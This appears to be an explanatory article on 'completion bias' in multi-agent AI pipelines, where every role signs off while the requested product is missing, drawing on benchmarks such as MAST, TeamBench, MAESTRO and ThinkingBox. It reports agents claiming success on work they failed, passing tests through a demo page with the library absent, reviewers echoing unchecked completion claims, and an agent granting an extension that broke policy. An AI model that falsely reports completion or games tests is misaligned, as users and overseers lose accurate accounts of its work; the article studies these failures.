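# Completion bias in AI agent teams: when every role signs off and the requested product is missing

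## How every role can sign off while the request goes unmet

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, so it can read and write files, run programs or query a database as well as produce text. Developers often divide a large piece of work among several agents. One plans, another builds and another reviews, while a controlling program or agent, the *orchestrator*, passes work between them and reports to the user. Each agent's assigned part is its *role*, and each transfer of work, or of a description of work, is a *handoff*. A role that finishes leaves a *receipt*, which is a record that it has met its own exit condition, such as "plan written", "tests pass" or "review approved".

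*Completion bias* here means a pipeline's tendency to treat a full set of receipts as proof that the user's request has been met. Each receipt covers a role's work, not the whole product, so every receipt can be present and accurate while the product lacks something the user explicitly asked for.

### The pipeline and its receipts

In the simplest arrangement, work moves in one direction through three roles.

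| Role | Receives | Produces | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request, in the user's own words | A list of tasks | "Plan written" |
| Implementer | The plan | Code, and tests of that code | "Tests pass" |
| Reviewer | The plan, the code and the test results | A verdict | "Review approved" |

The orchestrator finds three receipts and tells the user that the work is complete. Only the planner has read the request. The reviewer compares the code with the plan, so it does not check for anything the planner left out.

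Actual systems differ in which agents see the original request. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses a planner, solver and reviewer in sequence, and every agent receives the task instruction along with the previous agent's output. The verifier in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) also gets the original objective, with the proposed answer and supporting reports. In *TeamBench*, a benchmark for agent teams, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used operating-system permissions to control what each role sees. The planner reads the full specification but cannot edit anything. The executor edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief and the messages from other roles. The verifier reads the specification and the executor's logs, then writes the final verdict.

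Systems also differ in what evidence they require for a sign-off. The planner in *EvoMAS* (2026) tags each subtask TODO, DONE, FAILED or NEED-REFINE, and its instructions allow DONE only when an evaluator's feedback indicates success. In *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026), the worker responsible for the final deliverable must save it to an agreed file, and the reviewer reads that file. Both rules base the sign-off on something other than the role's own claim that the work is done, but neither can help if a necessary subtask was never listed.

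### An unsettled term

Other writers use "completion bias" for a different problem. M-CARE's *Completion Bias* (2026), a case report in medical format, applies the term to a single agent that finishes tasks it should have changed or dropped. The agent, Hazel_OC, completed all 289 tasks it tracked over 30 days. It then audited its own work and judged that it should have modified 49 of them midway and abandoned another 29. Such an agent may deliver exactly what the user asked for, but after the user no longer needs it.

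The report gives the problem a useful name, but its evidence is too weak to show how often the problem occurs. Every figure comes from the agent's own audit, and nobody else judged which tasks should have been stopped. The report attributes the problem to training on human feedback without identifying the underlying model. A supplement on another 200 tasks classes 66 of them, a third, as answers to questions nobody asked, but then gives a "task relevance" of 34%, which would mean that about two thirds were irrelevant.

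*MCAIR* (2026) uses a more closely related term, "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness", for an agent that fails a task but reports success. The term describes one agent's final report and resembles *false success*, a claim of completion that a check of the finished result contradicts. Completion bias concerns how a pipeline uses such reports to determine whether the request was met, which can go wrong even when every agent is honest.

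### Three gaps

Suppose that every receipt is true, so that each role really did meet its exit condition. Three further steps lead from there to a satisfied user:

exit conditions met → tasks done → parts work together → request met

A *receipt gap* occurs when a role has its receipt but has not done its task. This usually happens because the exit condition requires less than the task. A receipt can also be false, meaning that the role did not meet even the exit condition.

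A *composition gap* appears when each part works alone but the parts fail together.

A *coverage gap* occurs when the roles do everything the plan assigned to them, but those tasks together do not produce what the user requested.

All three gaps must therefore be closed before true receipts imply that the request was met. If one is open, the product may still be right, but the receipts no longer show that it is. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A coding agent had to rebuild a Python package and gave part of the job to a *subagent*, an agent that another agent starts. The task required certain package details to be available on import, but the subagent's instructions omitted this requirement. The package still passed every official test, but nothing in the delegation or the recorded checks showed that anyone had dealt with the requirement.

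### An invented example: the clinic booking site

In an invented example, a clinic in Berlin asks an agent team for a booking website with four requirements: patients can book an available slot online, the site emails each patient a confirmation, staff can cancel an appointment, and the staff calendar shows every appointment at the right time.

The planner lists three tasks: a booking form, a confirmation email and a calendar page. It leaves out cancellation by staff and records "plan written", which is true. The implementer builds the three parts and tests each one. Its email test uses a fake mail sender that accepts any message and delivers none, so the test passes although the site has no working mail server.

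The booking form saves two o'clock as 14:00 clinic time. The calendar page treats saved times as UTC, the international reference time, and adds two hours to convert them to Berlin summer time. Each module's tests use sample data in the format that module uses, so they all pass. The reviewer checks the plan, finds code and a passing test for each of the three tasks, and approves.

| Requirement | What the clinic gets | Gap |
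|---|---|---|
| Patients book online | A working form | None |
| Confirmation by email | No email ever leaves the site | Receipt: the test passes without real delivery |
| Staff can cancel | No such function | Coverage: the plan never mentioned it |
| Calendar shows the right time | A 14:00 appointment appears at 16:00 | Composition: two modules read the same number differently |

Every receipt here is true, but only one of the clinic's four requirements works. One could also fault the planner's receipt, since "plan written" does not require a complete plan. A reviewer who had the original request would probably notice the missing cancellation function, but could easily miss the other two faults, because code for both requirements exists and passes its tests. Finding those faults requires an *end-state check*, which tests what exists after the work is done. Someone has to book a slot, look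 for the message in a real mailbox and open the calendar.

### The gaps in real runs

Li and colleagues found that when the coding agent Kimi Code rebuilt a package called verifiers, its main agent left the core module unassigned. It gave five subagents the parsers and rubrics, the utilities and scripts, the documentation, the example environments and a mock client. One subagent reported that the missing classes prevented an end-to-end test, but the submitted package still passed none of the official tests.

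Such cases were uncommon in their sample. They annotated 1,062 runs of three coding agents and identified 804 instances of failure patterns. Of these, 16 involved work with no owner and 23 involved an incomplete brief to a subagent. Far more often, the main agent spent its time budget on too many subagents (154) or a subagent stopped before finishing (128). A subagent that stops early leaves no receipt, so an orchestrator that checks for one can at least detect that kind of failure.

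In *My AI Agent Said 'Done.' It Skipped an Entire Acceptance Criterion*, developer Vitaly D. gives a detailed account of the receipt gap in his own tool. He gave his pipeline a contract with ten *acceptance criteria*, checkable conditions the finished product must satisfy. One required a new response format for an existing part of a web service. The implementing agent never changed the relevant file. Its check for that criterion was a text search for a field name, which found nothing, but the agent reported success anyway. The orchestrator read the word SUCCESS and moved on. Three independent reviewers also missed the omission because, as Vitaly D. explains, reviewers audit the code in front of them and don't look for code that should be there. The receipt was false, and the exit condition was also too weak, since a comment containing the field name would have satisfied it.

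A report can be true and still hide that the requested product is missing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run a suite of 222 behavioural tests while they worked but could not read the tests' source. Seven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests even though at least one audited part of the library was missing or unused, because the agent had put the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page. One of the seven had no library directory. The experiment used single agents, so it covers only the implementer's step, but in a pipeline the implementer would pass "tests pass" on to the next role.

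Giving a reviewer the full specification provides only limited protection. The verifiers in *TeamBench* had it, but when they gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic grader, they approved it 49.4% of the time. The rate falls to 22.3% if the 942 missing verdicts are counted as failures instead of left out. Kim and colleagues found that some of the false approvals were "echo verdicts", in which the verifier repeated the executor's claim of completion without checking it against the requirements.

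Divided responsibility may itself encourage false reports of completion. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) measured the rate of such reports at 6.2% in scripted tasks across nine deployments. The rate rose to 64.4% when the experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much the reassignment contributed.

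Composition gaps are easy to produce on purpose. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) illustrates one with a price service. One agent adds a cache, a store of recently read prices, and makes the existing update function clear it. Meanwhile, another agent adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database. Both changes are correct alone and merge without conflict. But after a bulk update changes a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the cached price of 100.

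In tasks that Xia and colleagues built around real functions from the web framework Django, combining the patches broke tests in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the other change prevented this in 89 of 108. But on pairs of changes from Django's history, they found only one such failure in 834 runs. Human developers had already reviewed and merged those changes, so they had probably removed most clashes. The experiments establish the mechanism, but it remains unknown how often it occurs in unreviewed agent work.

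*The Specification Gap* (2026) describes a case similar to the clinic's time-zone fault. Two agents each wrote half of a program. One stored students, courses and scores as lists, while the other expected dictionaries, a different data structure. When a merging agent had the specification, its version passed 30 of 31 tests. When it had a report of the conflicts but no specification, its version passed 2.

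A receipt can also go out of date, because it describes the product as it stood when the role signed off. In 7 of 70 runs in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), the main agent made a total of 12 edits to modules that subagents had written, and after each edit at least five previously passing hidden tests failed. Of the 197 tests that failed, 108 never passed again.

### How requirements thin out across handoffs

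Coverage gaps become more likely as a pipeline gets longer. For example, a request with 20 requirements might pass from an orchestrator to a planner, then to a designer, and then to the implementer. If each requirement has a 95% chance of surviving each of these three handoffs, an average of about 17 will reach the implementer.

Suppose a request has 20 requirements, and each independently has a 95% chance of being kept at each of the three steps before the implementer. A given requirement then reaches the implementer with probability 0.95³, or about 0.857, so the implementer receives about 17 of the 20 on average. The probability of receiving all 20 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

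The 4.6% chance of a complete list assumes that losing one requirement doesn't change the chance of losing another, and that each handoff carries the same risk whatever happened before. The expected 17 surviving requirements doesn't depend on the first assumption, because averages add up whether or not requirements are lost together. If losses cluster, the chance of a complete list rises. If the requirements form four blocks of five, and each block survives or disappears as a unit, the chance is 0.857⁴, or about 54%. If all 20 form one block, it is about 86%, and the remaining 14% of users lose every requirement.

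Handoffs can depend on one another too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found a handoff loss in all six models tested and traced most of it to summaries of earlier summaries. Writing each summary from the original record removed that part of the loss. In the arithmetic above, a brief written directly from the user's request would not inherit earlier omissions, so only the last handoff could lose requirements. The implementer would then receive 19 of the 20 requirements on average, and all 20 about 36% of the time.

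Based on the available measurements, the guess of 0.95 may be too high, though the measurements do not convert directly to that figure. Kim and colleagues found that the executor retained, on average, 0.21 of the critical specification terms that the planner had passed on. This is a lower bound, because they counted only terms that appeared in the executor's tool inputs and outputs, and an agent can follow a requirement without repeating its words.

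Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied conditions that must be met before an agent may act, such as a security approval before sending a document. Direct copying preserved all of them. A light summary weakened 25%, and what they call a normal handoff weakened every one in 48 episodes. Often the handoff still mentioned the condition, for instance as a formality to complete later, but the condition no longer prevented the agent from acting. The handoffs differed in framing and format as well as length, and the study covered safety conditions, so 25% is not an estimate for ordinary product features. The study does show that counting the requirements a summary mentions will overstate how many remain binding.

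### What "done" can claim

The word "done" covers claims of very different strength. Dotta, creator of the agent-orchestration platform Paperclip, separates them in AI Engineer's conference talk *What Does Done Even Mean?* (2026). In a *producer's claim*, the implementer says the clinic's site is complete. *Independent review* means another party looked and found no obvious problem. *Verification* requires evidence that meets a stated standard, such as a confirmation message in a real mailbox. *Approval* comes from someone with the authority to accept the work, here perhaps the clinic's manager. The *real-world outcome* is whether patients and staff turn up at the same hour. Dotta also lists *accountability*, which means somebody takes responsibility for the decision.

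The clinic's pipeline had a producer's claim and a review, and it reported them to the user as if they were verification.

Approval does not guarantee that anyone checked the work. Kim and colleagues also ran sessions with one person and two agents. The median session lasted three minutes and involved two explicit actions, and the final verdict was a pass in 16 of 17. Dotta similarly expects that, at scale, people who must sign off on every task will end up performing "verification theater".

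His remedy is to replace the yes-or-no status with a record that names the artifact, the scope of the claim, the standard, the evidence, the verifier, the person who may sign off, the remaining risk and the next action. *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, a user's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, proposes something similar, with separate fields for implementation, evidence and review, so that progress in one does not automatically advance another. Both proposals come from practical experience, and neither includes measurements of how well it works.

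Vitaly D. built a version of this into his pipeline after the skipped criterion. A separate program, a simple *completion gate*, now reruns the check for every criterion before review begins and blocks the work if evidence is missing. On riskier work it also rejects checks that are too weak. He concedes that a subtly wrong implementation can still pass every check, and that an unreliable check will now halt correct work.

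## Agent teams that build software: ChatDev, MetaGPT and their successors

ChatDev and MetaGPT, two open-source systems from 2023, turn a short description of a program into code by having language models play the staff of a software company. Newer models and tools have overtaken both, so their success rates are outdated. Their records are still useful because researchers have studied them closely to find where the work went wrong, and many later agent teams divide a request in a similar way.

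### Two simulated companies

ChatDev divides a project into design, coding and quality assurance phases, and each phase into sub-tasks. Two agents handle each sub-task in conversation, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. The roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. A sub-task ends when an agent writes a fixed piece of text that the surrounding software looks for, and the next pair then takes over.

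ChatDev uses that marker as its record of completion, but the marker shows only that an agent considered the conversation finished. The pair may not have dealt with everything the user wanted.

MetaGPT works more like an assembly line. Each role follows a written procedure, modelled on the standard operating procedures of real companies, and produces a document for the next role. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect writes the design, and a project manager writes the task list. An engineer then writes the code and a quality engineer tests it. A role is finished once its document exists, and later roles work mainly from these documents.

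### How researchers classified the failures

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven multi-agent frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The others were HyperAgent, which repairs existing software; AppWorld, whose agents operate simulated phone and music apps; AG2, a general toolkit that they tested on mathematics; and two general-purpose systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus. On ProgramDev, a set of small programming tasks such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Sudoku, ChatDev produced a correct program 33.3% of the time and MetaGPT 40%.

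The researchers read more than 150 *trajectories*, the full records of the agents' messages, tool calls and results in each run, and based their fault categories on what they found rather than on a predefined list. Each annotator spent over 20 hours on this.

Three annotators then tested the categories by labelling the same trajectories independently, five at a time. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

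κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was only 0.24 on the first five trajectories. After they rewrote the definitions, it was 0.92 and 0.84 on two new sets. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 is the average of those two rounds, so it covers ten trajectories. In a further test on the two frameworks not used to build the taxonomy, kappa was 0.79.

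The result is MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares below come from the April 2025 version of the paper, which covers just over 200 trajectories.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Disobeying the task specification | 10.98% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 0.50% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 17.14% |
| | Losing conversation history | 3.33% |
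| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.82% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.33% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | 11.65% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.15% |
| | Withholding information | 1.66% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.17% |
| | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.98% |
| Verification | Terminating prematurely | 7.82% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 6.82% |
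| | Incorrect verification | 6.66% |

These percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures, so 7.82% is not the share of runs that stopped too early.

The collection later grew, and the dataset that accompanies the paper, *MAD*, contains 1,642 trajectories from eight benchmarks and five language models. In their October 2025 revision, Cemri and colleagues attribute 6.20% of failures to premature termination, 8.20% to missing or incomplete verification and 9.10% to incorrect verification. The combined share of the two verification faults rose from 13.48% to 17.3%.

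Labelling at that scale requires an *LLM judge*, a language model that assesses other agents' work. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 model their definitions and some examples, and its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because most failure modes are absent from most trajectories, so a judge can score well by answering "absent". The model missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had marked (a recall of 0.77), and about one in six of the failures it reported was not on the experts' list. The shares are reasonable for comparing common failure modes with rare ones, but differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

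Another reason the verification figures understate completion bias is that MAST classifies a failure by its origin, even when a reviewer later misses the fault. If the planner drops a requirement and a reviewer at the end of the pipeline signs off on the incomplete program, MAST can count this as a specification failure. The 17.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often reviewers let bad work through.

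### The chess program that passed its reviews

One of ChatDev's ProgramDev tasks was a chess game. The team wrote a program that passed every round of verification but accepted illegal moves.

Cemri and colleagues traced the approval to the verifier's checks, which covered such things as whether the code compiled and whether comments were missing. A program that lets a bishop move like a rook can pass both, so neither shows whether the program follows the rules of chess.

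This is a receipt gap at the reviewer's step. The rules of chess are public, so the verifier could have checked the program against them, or against one of the many existing implementations, without more detail from the user. The simplest end-state check would be to start the game, try an illegal move and see whether the program rejects it. Some later designs give that job to an evaluator agent that runs the product.

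A Tic-Tac-Toe game in the same study declared the wrong winner. It would also look complete to anyone who checked only for a board, two players and a result message.

In the study's Wordle example, a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and ChatDev produced a program with a small, fixed list of words. Whether this was a failure is debatable, since the original Wordle also drew its answers from a prepared list. The researchers then explicitly required that the game have no fixed word bank and pick a new word at random each day. ChatDev again produced a fixed list, and this version also accepted invalid input.

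Cemri and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the fault lies in how ChatDev interprets specifications. The example doesn't establish that, because the model behind the agents might have ignored the same sentence if it had worked alone. Testing this would require giving that model the identical prompt outside ChatDev. The two attempts do show that writing the requirement more clearly was not enough to make ChatDev meet it.

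### Two attempts to repair ChatDev

The researchers next changed ChatDev itself while keeping the user prompts and the underlying model, GPT-4o, the same. In one trial they rewrote the role specifications, and the success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. In another, adding a verification step for the task's high-level objectives to the existing code checks raised success on ProgramDev by 15.6 points.

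The larger gain came from the change aimed most directly at the chess problem. A reviewer who asks whether the program meets its objective can find faults that a compiler can't. But the improved ChatDev still failed on most tasks. The paper gives its original success rate as 33.33% in one place and its failure rate as 75% in another, which implies 25% success, so a gain of 15.6 points brings it to about 49% or 41%.

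The gains are also small in absolute numbers. In a set of 32 programs, three more correct ones would raise the score by 9.4 percentage points, and five would raise it by 15.6. The paper reports that the interventions brought a statistically significant improvement, but a difference of a few programs is weak evidence for choosing one design over another.

Cemri and colleagues consider both repairs insufficient. Several kinds of failure remained, and completion rates that had been low stayed low. They call for deeper changes to how agents are organised, how they communicate, what context they keep and where verification takes place. They want checks during the work as well as at the end, some on small units of code and others on the user's objectives. They also conjecture that better models alone will not remove these failures, just as an organisation of capable people can still fail if it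 is badly structured.

### Failures that raise no error

Some failures in a pipeline produce visible errors. In one AppWorld run, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address, although the app's documentation required a phone number as the username. The phone agent had that information but reported only that the credentials were wrong, and the login failed repeatedly. The task failed, but the rejected logins were at least errors that an orchestrator could react to.

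*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how common quiet failures are in three general-purpose agent designs. CRAG retrieves documents and grades them before answering, Plan-and-Execute draws up a plan and revises it as steps finish, and LATS searches through a tree of possible actions. All three worked on the same tasks with six language models from the Gemini and GPT families, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct.

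Among the runs that failed, the causes divided as follows:

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Class in MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Output missing or too vague | 47.61% | Silent |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | Explicit |
| Exception, a software error | 6.38% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.54% | Explicit |

Silent failures made up 75.17% of failed runs, not all runs, according to the paper's total, although its two rows add up to 75.27%. In these failures, the system finished normally and returned a wrong answer that looked like a result.

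Exceptions and timeouts, which ordinary monitoring software would catch, made up only 8.24% of failures. An empty answer is also easy to detect, but someone has to write a test for it. An orchestrator that checks only whether each agent finished without an error could miss more than 90% of failures.

The study tested each system's final output on question-answering tasks, so it does not show that the same proportions hold for software teams, where a compiler or test suite catches some mistakes. The finer categories are also uncertain. When Ma, Chen and colleagues gave the final answers to three other judge models, the judges often agreed on whether an answer was right but disagreed about the type of failure. For example, when an agent apologized that it could not answer, one judge labeled the response an empty answer and another labeled it a wrong fact.

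MAESTRO also recorded the opposite mistake in some Plan-and-Execute runs, where the executing agent found the correct answer but the replanning agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. Adding a role with the power to reject work helps only if that role can judge the work correctly.

### Cursor's browser experiment

By January 2026, agent teams had become far larger than ChatDev's. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes how the code editor company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on single projects for weeks.

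Cursor first tried agent teams without a hierarchy. Agents of equal status claimed tasks in a shared file, and a lock prevented two of them from taking the same one. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. A looser locking scheme removed the wait, but the agents chose small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for hard problems or for making the whole project work.

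Cursor then separated the roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker completed a task and submitted the change without considering the rest of the project. A judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, says the judge determined whether the project was complete. The judge's decision was therefore the closest this design came to a final sign-off.

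Lin reports that the new arrangement solved most of the coordination problems. As a demonstration, Cursor set the agents to build a web browser from scratch. They ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code in about 1,000 files. The post includes a screenshot of the browser and a link to the source code, but it gives no acceptance criteria, build result or test score for the browser and does not describe what the judge examined.

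The same post gives more specific evidence about another project, in which agents converted part of Cursor's own product from one web framework to another. Lin writes that the result was passing the company's automated checks but still needed careful review. The post has no comparable statement of what had and had not been verified in the browser. A headline in The Decoder nevertheless called it a working browser, and Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) refers to the January work as how the company "built a web browser".

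A million lines of code show that the workers were productive, but they are weak evidence that the browser was complete, since a project can grow every day while an essential part remains missing. The experiment is therefore useful mainly for what it shows about organisation. When no one was responsible for the whole project, the agents avoided the hard parts. Assigning roles helped, according to Cursor, but it left planners and a judge to assess the project as a whole.

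Cursor had also tried an *integrator*, a role for quality control and resolving conflicts between changes. It dropped the role, which created more bottlenecks than it solved, and Lin says that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. But the integrator was also meant to control quality, and changes can merge without conflict and still cause a fault, as the two behind the stale cached price did.

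### Weak models or a badly organised team?

One explanation for all this is that the models were not good enough, and *MASLab* (2025) provides direct evidence for it. The paper examined the errors of AgentVerse, a system that begins by recruiting a set number of agents in a prescribed format. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting mistakes accounted for 22% of failures on one set of science questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. In those cases, the team never produced a final answer because the model could not follow the format.

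Failures such as a missing answer are easy to notice, though, and a developer can reduce formatting errors with software that constrains the output. These failures better explain why a weak model breaks a pipeline than why a pipeline approves a broken product.

Lin's observations are more relevant to premature termination. In Cursor's long runs, GPT-5.2 stayed focused and implemented things completely, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier and take shortcuts. If that is right, the choice of model affects how soon an agent declares itself finished. This is a company's informal impression, without figures, but it fits the idea that some of the failures classified under verification in MAST come from the model.

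The main evidence that organisation matters comes from the repairs to ChatDev. They raised its success rate while the model, GPT-4o, stayed the same, so the team's design must have caused some of the failures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, go further and attribute most multi-agent failures to coordination. They cite Cemri and colleagues for failure rates of 41% to 87% "in production" and for the claim that 79% of failures arise from specification and coordination rather than from the model.

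Neither figure supports such a strong conclusion. The failure rates come from benchmarks, not production use, and the benchmark differs for most systems. The 79% is the sum of MAST's first two groups, which classify failures by what went wrong in the run, not by whether a better model would have avoided them. "Disobeying the task specification" is in the first group, yet Cemri and colleagues list the model's failure to understand or follow instructions among its possible causes.

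Nechepurenko and Shuvalov identify a weakness in most comparisons of agent teams. A new design often adds context, tool use or model calls along with its new roles, and any improvement may come from those additions. In the ChatDev repair, too, the added verification step gave the team another look at the task's objectives, and the same extra effort might have helped a single agent. The source of the improvement matters little to a developer who only wants a better product, but it matters to the claim that organisation was the cause.

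They tried to separate the two in their own experiment. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the outcomes of 100 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket under five coordination schemes. They kept the tools, the prompt template and the limit on each response the same, and gave the agents no web search. Before the test, the researchers predicted how each scheme would affect two qualities of a forecast: whether its probabilities match how often events occur, and how well it separates events that happen from those that don't. Three of the five predictions were right about the direction of the effect, but no difference between any two schemes remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At this sample size, even a careful test could not show that one way of organising the team was better than another. Forecasting also has no equivalent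 of a missing module or a faulty build.

*MAESTRO* suggests that both the model and the agent architecture affect results. GPT-4o-mini tended to give confident wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to return nothing. The CRAG architecture averaged 70.6% accuracy against 48.3% for Plan-and-Execute, whereas newer or larger models did not consistently improve results. CRAG did better partly because it was built for information retrieval, which these tasks required.

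Verification remains a problem with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. The frequency of incorrect verification differed more between the two than that of any other failure mode. With Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, with Kimi K2 in 83% and 43%, and with GPT-OSS-120B in 94% and 50%. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because an agent can only approve an erroneous output if there is one. Still, the rates in failed runs are high for models much more capable than those that ran ChatDev. The paper's overall shares of failure modes largely match the revised figures from Cemri and colleagues, including 6.2% for premature termination and 9.1% for incorrect verification, so they should not count as an independent replication.

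A simple calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before review, and let *q* be the share of faulty programs that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer approves every correct program, the share of approved programs that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

| Correct before review (*p*) | Faulty programs rejected (*q*) | Correct among those approved |
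|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 89% |

The first row resembles what ChatDev would have been if its review had caught nothing. A better model raises *p*, so the product is right more often. But when *q* is zero, approval adds no information, however good the model is. The TeamBench verifiers achieved a *q* of roughly 50% when they gave a verdict.

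Weak models therefore explain much of why early agent teams wrote faulty programs, but less of why the teams approved them. A more capable reviewer may go beyond its instructions and try an illegal move in a game, but a pipeline that requires only compilation and comments will also accept approval from a reviewer that doesn't. The evidence that organisation is the main cause of failure overall is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. The case for blaming organisation is stronger for the sign-off itself, because the team's designer chooses the exit condition.

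## Workflows and robot tasks where every step passes and the task fails

An agent that changes a hotel booking or stacks toy blocks works through many small steps, and software can check most of them as they happen. The booking system returns a result or an error, and the gripper either holds the block or doesn't. Two benchmarks from 2026, ThinkingBox for office work and RUIBench for robots, record these steps and test the final result. Both use single agents, so they test an agent's steps and its final claim but not handoffs between agents.

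### Office tasks with a known correct result

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, developed by researchers from Microsoft and four universities. It contains 507 tasks from five fictional companies: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. The agent has the company's written policy and uses software tools to read and change company records. It talks to a simulated customer or employee, who gives some details only when asked. Each model attempts every task 20 times, starting from the same records each time.

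The benchmark compares the database at the end of each attempt with a single correct final state. A missing update, a wrong value, a duplicate ticket or a change to someone else's record all count as failures. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks one point in the agent's final message, such as whether it kept a confidential detail private. Each check *c* gives 0 or 1, and the verdict is their product:

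V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check therefore makes the whole result zero. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) had already scored agents by comparing the final database with a goal state.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* uses the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room to explain why a test should check the saved booking. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special-requests field is still empty. Checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls instead could wrongly fail an agent that reads the support ticket first, or repeats a lookup, but still does the job correctly.

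### What simpler checks let through

Li, Ko and their co-authors then tested how many failed attempts would have passed simpler checks. They applied three increasingly strict rules to 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed the database comparison or another required check.

| Rule for accepting an attempt | Failed attempts that pass | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's last message marks the task as done and asks no question | 67,763 | 84.86% |
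| The agent also made at least one tool call that changes records | 64,586 | 80.88% |
| The last tool result also contains no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.24% |

The other 41,827 attempts succeeded. Even if all of them passed the strictest rule, they would make up only 44% of the attempts that passed it (41,827 of 95,524), compared with 34% of all attempts. An orchestrator that relied on these signals would get some information about each attempt, but would still accept more failed attempts than successful ones.

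The 67.24% figure can include failures with errors earlier in the run, because the strictest rule applies only to the last tool result. When Li and colleagues sorted failures by type, an average of 79.9% across 14 models involved a tool error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. On that average, every call worked in at most about a fifth of failures.

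One employee, for example, asked the agent to upgrade his read-only access to an administration panel. The tool refused because he already had access, but the agent told him it had upgraded his access. The first two rules would accept this attempt, but the third would catch the error. If the agent had then made any successful call, such as opening a ticket, the third rule would have missed it too.

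### A payment extension that broke the rules

In one attempt at an insurance task, every tool call succeeded. Maria Rodriguez, a simulated customer, was seven days late with a $210 payment and asked for an extension.

| What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|
| Looked up the customer and her policy | A policy in its grace period |
| Read her customer profile | "Preferred" tier, no fraud flag |
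| Read the billing account | $210 overdue |
| Asked for her date of birth | A date of birth |
| Read her history of payment arrangements | Two in the past 12 months |
| Opened a support ticket that mentioned the two arrangements | Ticket created |
| Granted an extension to 15 October | Extension accepted, count now three |
| Marked the ticket as solved | Ticket updated |

The agent then told Maria her new due date and said she now had three arrangements in 12 months. The insurer allows customers in her tier only two, so the correct final state had no new extension. The agent had found the fact that ruled out the extension and had written it in the ticket.

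This attempt would pass all three rules. The billing tool carried out the call without enforcing the limit, so the successful call showed only that the extension now existed. If the tool had enforced the limit, the mistake would have caused a visible error. Designers can build in such checks for rules they know in advance, but a tool for adding room requests cannot detect that an agent never used it.

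Maria got what she asked for, but the agent failed under the insurer's rules, which ThinkingBox treats as part of the task. In another example, a customer asked for the status of a ticket, received the right answer and thanked the agent. The attempt still failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold, which company policy required. ThinkingBox's failure rate therefore counts broken company rules as well as unmet requests, so it isn't the share of users whose requests went unmet. A business would want to know about both kinds of failure.

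The benchmark also doesn't check the agent's final message in 477 of its 507 tasks, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes. The tasks are synthetic, and each has only one acceptable final state, which excludes requests that a company could reasonably settle in several ways.

### One success out of twenty

Repeating each task shows how little a single successful test proves about the next attempt.

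| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 360 | 231 |
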